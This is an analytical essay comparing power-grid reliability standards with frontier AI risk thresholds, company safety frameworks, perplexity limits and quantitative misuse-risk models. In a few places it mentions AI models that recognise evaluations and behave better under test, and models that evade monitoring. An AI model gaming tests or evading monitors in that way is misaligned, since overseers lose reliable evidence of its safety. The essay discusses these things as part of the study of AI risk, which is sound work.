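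The software was also hard to check. Tournebise reports that validation took about 80 percent of the time set aside for the test, because no equivalent program existed for comparison. Outsiders would have trouble checking the inputs. An operator that wanted to sell more transmission capacity could choose low failure rates and a low cost for a blackout, and it might take decades of experience to prove those estimates wrong.

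Strbac, Djapic and colleagues criticize N-1 for treating a grid as having no risk if it passes and an unacceptable risk if it fails. Yet they count its simplicity and transparency as strengths, since customers can see why a company wants to invest. They leave open whether a standard should cover failures with a common cause, partly because there is too little data on how often these happen and how much damage they do. They also see no rigorous basis for an acceptable level of risk that everyone involved would trust. If regulators replaced N-1, they would therefore have to choose a number for acceptable risk, which they can avoid under the present rule.

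Spare capacity held under N-1 for the loss of one line also helps with forecast errors and with some failures that nobody thought to simulate. Part of this capacity will look wasteful in an optimization that includes only the listed failures.

Operators need not treat every failure alike. The French operator already prepares for a double failure on the southeastern corridor in some weather conditions, and the Dutch regulator allows exceptions to N-1 during maintenance when compliance would cost more than it is worth. Ovaere and Proost suggest adding likely double failures to the list of failures operators prepare for and removing single failures that are very improbable or would do little harm. GARPUR recommends that operators begin by calculating the probability and cost of the failures they already study, so that they can see where N-1 is most wasteful without abandoning it.

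These changes would do little about a failure that the model can't represent. The French prototype left out reactive power and dynamic effects, so a probabilistic rule based on it would have missed the Iberian cascade even with perfectly accurate failure rates.

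## What today's AI risk thresholds measure

Like the N-1 rule, most of the limits that developers and regulators place on frontier AI contain no probability. They tie precautions to something an engineer can measure or test, such as the computing power used to train a model or the model's ability to help someone make a weapon. To know whether the precautions are enough, someone has to work out how the measurement relates to actual harm, and developers mostly do this informally.

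### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to evaluate the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

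A developer can forecast this number before training begins, but it is a poor measure of harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guiding a person with a basic science degree through making a chemical weapon. This is closer to harm, but the danger also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared.

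An outcome threshold describes the harm itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a threshold is incomplete as a limit unless it also states how likely the harm is allowed to be. The one-in-ten standard is also incomplete, because it limits how often shortages happen but not how large they are.

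A risk threshold combines likelihood and severity. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries:

- In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.
- In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

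An AI version of a grid reliability target might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found no developer with a clear limit of this kind. At a summit in South Korea that year, 16 companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but under the agreement they could define those thresholds by model capabilities instead of risk estimates.

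### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are right in principle but that risk estimates are too unreliable to use in deciding whether a company may release a model. They suggest that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

To turn a risk limit into a capability threshold, a company builds a risk model of how a capability could cause harm. It then looks for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and for safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

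Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 0.001 expected biological attacks a year, and the risk model is simply:

added attacks per year = groups that try × added chance that each succeeds

If 20 groups try each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. The developer would then need a test to tell whether a model gives that much help. If safeguards kept nine groups in ten from using the model, it could give ten times as much help and still meet the limit. (All these numbers are invented.)

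This approach lets a company estimate the harm from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units and hold both to the same level of risk. It also requires the company to consider how likely the harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

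A company that fixes its limit in advance also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it can still be tempted to produce a low estimate, which Koessler and colleagues list as one objection to their own proposal. Another is that someone has to weigh the harms of a general-purpose technology against its benefits and the cost of safeguards. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

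### The parallel with reserve margins

A capability threshold relates to risk roughly as a reserve margin relates to LOLE. The margin is easier to check, but it indicates LOLE only as accurately as the simulation that links the two. Texas entered the winter of 2021 with a projected margin of about 50 percent, but that helped little when plants froze at the same time.

The invented risk model could fail in a similar way. If 200 groups try each year instead of 20, the same capability threshold allows ten times the risk. Nobody would discover this by testing the AI model, because the result would be the same. The right threshold can also change as the number of attackers grows or defenses improve, so a developer would have to recalculate it regularly, as PJM does with its reserve margin.

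Grid planners have much better evidence for the link. They have breakdown records from thousands of generators, while AI developers have no comparable record of attacks that succeeded because of a model. Planners also usually start with a risk target and derive the margin from it. Most AI developers have written capability thresholds without saying how much risk they are meant to allow. Those thresholds resemble the 15 percent margin that NERC assumes for some areas that supply no figure of their own. That margin may be adequate, but it doesn't come from a study of the area's risk.

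Anthropic once used something even closer to a reserve margin. Its first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold buffer so that its tests would give warning well before a larger model reached a dangerous capability. In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) includes a 2024 admission that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It couldn't predict the buffer with confidence using its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. The 2024 version of the policy dropped the fixed number.

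### What the company frameworks and the EU Code limit

The main company frameworks all rely on capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, gives each developer more choice.

| Framework | What the limit describes | Probability of harm | Who sets and applies it | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
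| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capabilities and how people use the system | None | The board approves the policy; the chief executive and a designated officer judge the risk | Planned safeguards and public reports |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | None | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical |
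| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | None | The company's own governance bodies | Safeguards and a safety review before release |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Optional | Each developer, under the European Commission's supervision | More safeguards, or restricting or withdrawing the model |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which use words such as "significantly" and "plausible" instead of probabilities. One covers systems that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A stricter one covers systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

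In February 2026, Anthropic changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed certain thresholds only with stronger safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which the company would stop training unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

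The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much of the same risk, the board and a separate trust also have to approve. Anthropic has described its new Risk Reports as quantifying risk, but the policy sets no maximum level for the results.

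*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, where Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper, considers the reports a gain in transparency, though they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it would not follow in practice. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Texas regulators made a choice similar to Anthropic's when they refused to let a failed reliability test trigger automatic changes to the electricity market.

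OpenAI's High threshold covers capabilities that could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and its Critical threshold covers capabilities that could open new ones. Under its framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, so the risk it accepts depends partly on what others do. Google DeepMind runs "early warning" tests to catch a model before it reaches a critical capability level. These tests provide some margin, but Google DeepMind doesn't specify how much in its framework.

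Developers who sign the EU Code have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They may base these tiers on estimates of risk, but don't have to. They must also add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and for improvements made after testing. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin or the level of risk it should achieve, so each developer chooses its own limit by judgment, much as a utility did in 1947.

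xAI, the developer of Grok, does publish numbers. In its August 2025 framework, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the same questions could check these rates, but they measure how a model behaves on a chosen set of prompts. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a user who rephrased a question ten times would have a 40 percent chance of getting at least one answer. How much harm would follow is a separate question.

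### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a number, but that number measures the speed of progress rather than the chance of harm. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly due largely to automation, and continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

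Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, the combined gain in a year would be about 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic had trouble settling on this definition. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It rewrote the threshold later that month. In April it clarified that it meant double the progress in AI capabilities, not double researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools speed up research only enough to offset a slowdown from other causes. As with "one day in ten years", people could agree on the number and still disagree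 about what to count.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it called an early warning. So a model can cross a capability threshold while the risk is still low.

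Whether the threshold had been crossed was a close judgment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

After an 11-week investigation, METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The choice of method can therefore decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold of twice the earlier pace.

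On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading.

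Grid planners also act on expectations. LOLE is a forecast, and a planner who waited to observe too many shortages would build power plants years too late. Anthropic has a similar reason to act on what it expects, because benchmark results show acceleration only after the research behind them is finished. In an earlier amendment to the filing, it admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

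But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The filing doesn't specify which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. FERC's Order 747 at least required planners to document the assumptions behind their reserve margins.

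Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research and test its models' alignment and safeguards more thoroughly. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. If a Risk Report on such models leaves out important information, Anthropic has to get an outside review of the report. After the declaration, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications".

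### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that all developers could use (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone.

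Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. A model reads in small units called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The calculation uses the probability p that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p) over all tokens in the test

perplexity = e^loss

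A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Better predictions lower both numbers.

The measure has an advantage over a compute threshold because it also captures gains from more efficient training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that it is a good candidate for one shared measure and quotes a METR employee who prefers it to compute for this reason.

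Those gains may be large. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyze OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which makes comparison with other companies difficult. Two developers who reported the same loss on different text could have quite different models, just as two regions that report an LOLE of 0.1 can face different risks. Pachocki acknowledged this problem and three others: loss is little help in deciding what to do in practice, it doesn't capture progress made outside pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown.

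Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the attempt to find shared measures, but described three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

The most basic problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall capability measure. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses are also roughly the same,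 and attributes much of the 22-point difference to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its abilities. Larsen and colleagues make the same objection, pointing out that a model that never used the letter Z would have a worse loss but could still be extremely capable.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1 percent of the tokens in a test contain a Z, and a developer trains its model to give them one ten-thousandth of their normal probability. That adds 0.01 × ln(10,000), or about 0.09, to the loss. If OpenAI's figures use the same units, this would cancel about four years of progress at the pre-2026 pace, yet the model might be almost as useful as before.

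Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a requirement to argue convincingly that a model is safe, because it is at least a concrete number. They think a temporary cap on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development.

Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on shortage hours can distort battery use on the grid in a similar but milder way.

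Kaplan wants developers to track three things besides loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover much of what loss doesn't measure, although the speedup is hard to estimate, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how quickly a fixed limit on perplexity would go out of date. Downloadable models with the same perplexity became more capable at about half the pace of the best downloadable models (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. A regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep tightening the cap.

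## Whether the risk from a frontier AI model can be calculated

Grid planners can calculate LOLE because they can define a shortage, look up how often thousands of similar generators break down, and assume that next year's grid will mostly resemble this year's. They also know how an extra power plant will change the result. AI analysts can do some of this for common crimes such as ransomware, but almost none of it for catastrophes that have never happened. Researchers have still estimated a few kinds of AI risk, but their estimates range so widely that they advise against basing decisions on them.

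### The inputs behind LOLE, tested on AI

A defined event is the easiest input to reproduce for AI, because an analyst can define a successful ransomware attack about as clearly as a power shortage. Calculating the total risk from one AI model is much harder, because a general-purpose model could contribute to many kinds of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They acknowledge that covering much more of cyber risk would take many more risk models.

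A grid consists of separate parts, so planners can map how its generators, lines and transformers connect, then combine their failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses power infrastructure as its example of a system that suits this method. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like that. Analysts of AI misuse therefore divide the attack into stages instead, and estimate how much the model improves an attacker's chances at each one.

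Analysts estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks have poorer records than grid planners, who can use NERC's database of breakdowns. Criminals publish little about their work, and mostly about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can't report attacks they never noticed. An analyst can find out roughly how many companies paid a ransom but not how many attacks failed, and needs both numbers to calculate a success rate.

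Breakdown rates also change slowly, while AI models improve fast. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, solved 12.5 percent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55 percent.

Finally, a planner who adds a generator can calculate how much LOLE will fall. An AI developer can add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release, but rarely knows how much each measure reduces the risk, because a blocked attacker may get around the safeguard or switch to another company's model. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out and assumed that attackers could use all of a model's capabilities.

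Experts from AI companies and from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed some of these obstacles at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute describe the discussion in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants gave two main reasons why AI developers can't simply copy those industries' numerical limits. Frontier models are new and constantly changing, with little data on past incidents, and they have too many uses for anyone to estimate all the risks. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a good answer to the lack of incident data, but engineers could record the failure rates of a new reactor's pumps and valves, and they didn't have to estimate how often people would use reactors to commit crimes.

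### From a scenario to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose a scenario.
2. Break it into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Pick a measurable sign of AI ability, such as a benchmark score.
5. Estimate how each factor changes as the score rises.
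6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm.

For cyberattacks, the factors fit together like this:

expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The most detailed worked example is in the cyber report and concerns criminal groups of about ten people with about $1 million to spend. They break into small and medium-sized companies through a flaw in a public-facing web application, steal the companies' data, encrypt the files and demand a ransom.

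Nobody keeps a register of such groups, so the analysts assumed that about 700 affiliates work with ransomware services. They estimated what share were groups of the right size, attacked companies of the right size, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through a web flaw. That left about 10 groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. Three methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attempts a year per group, and the analysts settled on 200.

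An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiplied the chances of success at each stage, assuming each time that the previous stage had worked:

| Stage | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
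| Gathering the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The best estimates multiply to 6.4 percent. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average. Most of this is the cost of recovery, since only about 30 percent of victims pay the ransom. The expected loss is then:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

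As a check, the analysts scaled up these groups' ransom income to cover all ransomware criminals. They got about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This is only a rough check, because an overestimate of one factor can cancel an underestimate of another.

Because the four factors are multiplied together, modest changes in each can change the loss substantially. If AI raised each factor by 20 percent, the loss would roughly double. Errors in the estimates compound in the same way, so if each estimate were half the true value, the true loss would be 16 times the calculated loss.

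### Asking experts what AI adds

The hardest step is estimating how the factors change when attackers use AI. In a pilot study, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, the stage where criminals must create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

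The researchers showed the experts five Cybench exercises of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each exercise, the experts judged how likely the criminals were to succeed if that was the hardest exercise their AI could solve. They estimated the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with models that could solve the whole benchmark.

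Much of the uncertainty came from a split between two discussion groups that had seen the same material. For the hardest exercise, three experts in one group gave 70 to 75 percent, while two in the other each gave 38 percent. The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that could solve such problems would help them a great deal. The second group thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, that real malware development is messier, and that few people know how to use AI well for it. More Cybench results wouldn't settle this, because the experts disagreed about what the results meant for real attacks.

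The pilot was also small and rushed. Only seven experts stayed to the end, and they had 15 minutes for each exercise. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. Each scenario needed about 50 estimates from every expert, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different specialties. They tested both methods on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases over ten times as much.

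Even the simulated experts' estimates covered a wide range. With the best AI of October 2025, the most likely ransomware loss was $103 million a year, with a 5 percent chance that it was below $8.8 million and a 5 percent chance that it was above $1.75 billion. (The $102 million without AI is not directly comparable, because it is a product of best estimates.) A grid study with the same relative uncertainty around 0.1 days a year would put LOLE between one shortage day in 117 years and 1.7 shortage days a year.

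In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk fell when attackers had AI. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the average, so the fall may be partly an artifact of the method. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which stages of an attack AI helps with most.

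### Measuring one input

An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

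Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent), but this difference fell just short of significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

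So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The range is too wide to show whether a model meets a regulator's limit. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that an AI model may raise each group's chance of carrying out a biological attack by at most one in 20,000. If the chance without AI is one in 10,000 and AI multiplies it by 1.4, the model narrowly passes. If AI multiplies it by 2.6, the model adds more than three times the permitted risk. The trial's results are consistent with both multipliers. Its tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so the results don't translate directly into the chance of an attack.

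The trial also gives reason for caution about expert estimates. Before it began, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear.

But the result was soon out of date. Participants got Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the trial, four days before the trial ended in August 2025. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, Anthropic was assessing Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the participants' difficulties may also have been temporary. For example, the AI models often gave them wrong genetic sequences, but newer specialized biology tools make fewer such errors. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

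A grid planner can reuse last year's breakdown rates in next year's study with modest corrections, but an AI developer would have to repeat an eight-week trial for every major model, and might release the next model before the results were ready.

### Estimating in orders of magnitude

With inputs this uncertain, one option is to give up on precise numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihood and severity into broad bands that span orders of magnitude, and ask analysts to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. Murray and colleagues summarize their likelihood formula as:

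P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an analyst can estimate each of these only to within a factor of ten, the result can vary by a factor of a thousand. Bands this wide would be useless for enforcing the one-in-ten standard, because an LOLE of 0.1 could fall in the same band as an LOLE of 0.6, roughly the level PJM may have reached after its failed auction. They could still distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million, which may be all the evidence supports.

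### Attackers and models that adapt

Attackers, unlike generators, look for ways around the precautions taken against them. Murray and colleagues give the example of Cl0p, a ransomware group that was known for both stealing and encrypting data and now increasingly just steals it. A model of its old methods would soon be out of date. Defenders also adapt, possibly with AI, and the cyber models could overestimate the harm because they leave this out. They could also underestimate it, since they don't include entirely new kinds of attack.

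New kinds of attack are a problem for any method that multiplies a baseline rate. If amateurs never attack uranium-processing plants today, the baseline is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The analyst then has to guess how many would try once AI made such attacks possible.

AI models can also distort the measurements. Wisakanto and colleagues list situational awareness, a model's ability to reason about its own circumstances, among the features that make AI systems hard to assess. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a developer can't tell from a good result whether the model is safe or has recognized the test. Some Texas plant owners also overestimated how ready their power plants were for the cold, but an engineer can at least inspect a plant.

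Murray and colleagues partly account for rapid change by linking each factor to a benchmark score, so an analyst can look up the risk for a new model without interviewing the experts again. But this works only until models can solve every task in the benchmark, and only if attackers and defenders otherwise behave as they did when the experts made their estimates.

### The estimate hidden in a capability threshold

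SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that developers can't avoid estimating risk, which weakens these objections to calculating it. A company that sets a capability threshold and decides which safeguards are enough beyond it has already accepted some level of risk without stating it.

SaferAI illustrates this with a typical conversation about ASL-3, a set of safeguards that Anthropic assigned to models with certain dangerous capabilities. One person thinks the safeguards are too weak because an attack could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5 percent and considers this acceptable, because it would be hard to get much lower and inaction is at least as risky. That amounts to accepting at least 50,000 expected deaths, a figure that doesn't appear in the threshold.

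SaferAI suspects that some companies already make numerical risk estimates in private but don't publish them because the numbers seem unserious. Critics then have nothing specific to challenge. SaferAI says early risk estimates for nuclear reactors were also poor, but making them pushed experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside scrutiny.

A numerical prediction is also much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that AI will help attackers "significantly". Murray and colleagues point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses stay flat, analysts know they have to look for a mistake.

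SaferAI is right that every threshold involves a judgment about risk, but it may not be possible to work out what that judgment implies in numbers. Economists could calculate the value of lost load that one-in-ten implies because they had a working model of shortages. The same calculation for an AI threshold, using a risk model whose results span a factor of 200, would give an answer about as uncertain as those results. Even a perfect calculation wouldn't settle how much risk to accept, and participants at the Paris summit warned that "quantification bias" can hide how far a probabilistic limit depends on value judgments.

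### Frequent harms and unprecedented ones

Participants at the summit also warned against holding every kind of AI risk to the same standard of evidence, because cybercrime is well established and the risks from autonomous AI are newer. An estimate of a harm is much easier to check when the harm happens often.

The ransomware example implies about 128 successful attacks a year. If attacks were independent, chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 20, so a doubling would stand out within a year, provided victims reported attacks consistently. The damage from each attack is also roughly bounded, because a small company can pay only so much. Each year, analysts could compare their forecast with the actual losses and correct it. They might still struggle to tell how much of a change was due to AI.

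Suppose an attack that would kill millions of people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The chance of a decade without one is 99 percent, and if AI doubled the risk, it would still be 98 percent. The one-in-ten standard lies between this case and the previous one, since a grid that exactly meets it has a 37 percent chance of a decade without a supply shortfall.

The absence of past attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, as Murray and colleagues note for biological weapons, but the limit is weak. If a kind of attack has not happened in 30 years and the risk has been steady, an analyst can be 95 percent confident that it happens less than about once every ten years on average. Showing with the same confidence that it happens less than once every thousand years would take about 3,000 years without an attack. Most of the past 30 years also predate capable AI.

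Severity is also harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the average damage and a range around it, but they doubt that people can judge rare, extreme losses this way. They suggest modeling the extremes separately and telling decision-makers how likely the harm is to exceed a given amount. Texas uses a similar measure when it limits the share of simulations with very long outages. But Texas planners had at least one storm like Uri to simulate. Analysts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe would have to make assumptions about the event itself, how often it happens and how much damage it does.

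## Who could choose an acceptable level of AI risk, and how

Even if analysts could estimate the risk from an AI model well enough to compare it with a limit, someone would still have to choose the limit. A regulator could weigh the cost of safeguards against the harm they prevent, copy a figure from nuclear power or aviation, or adopt whatever number experts settle on, as utilities did with the one-day-in-ten-years standard. These methods can produce limits that differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

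### What a safeguard is worth

Cost-benefit analysis works for AI much as it does for power plants, where planners divide the cost of new capacity by the value of lost load. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies, so the deaths would cost $10 trillion. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year is then worthwhile if it cuts the yearly probability of the catastrophe by at least:

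$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 10,000

On average, that would save 100 lives a year at $10 million each. A safeguard costing $100 million would have to cut the probability by only 1 in 100,000. A developer who follows this rule keeps adding safeguards until the next one costs more than it saves, and accepts whatever risk remains. The acceptable risk is therefore higher when safeguards are more expensive.

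The developer also has to estimate how much each safeguard reduces the risk. If that estimate were as uncertain as the ransomware losses Murray and colleagues calculated, a safeguard with a best estimate of $1 billion a year in benefits might be worth $85 million or $17 billion.

The arithmetic gives unusable answers for human extinction. Valuing 8 billion people at $10 million each gives $80,000 trillion, roughly 700 times what the world produces in a year. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then be worth about seven years of world output, which nobody could pay. Economists infer the $10 million from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that this figure implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1 percent risk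 of death, when US output per person is about $85,000 a year.

Extinction is also irreversible. A utility that builds too few power plants can learn from the shortages and build more. Jones cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman showing that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harm is irreversible. A simple comparison of harms and benefits leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

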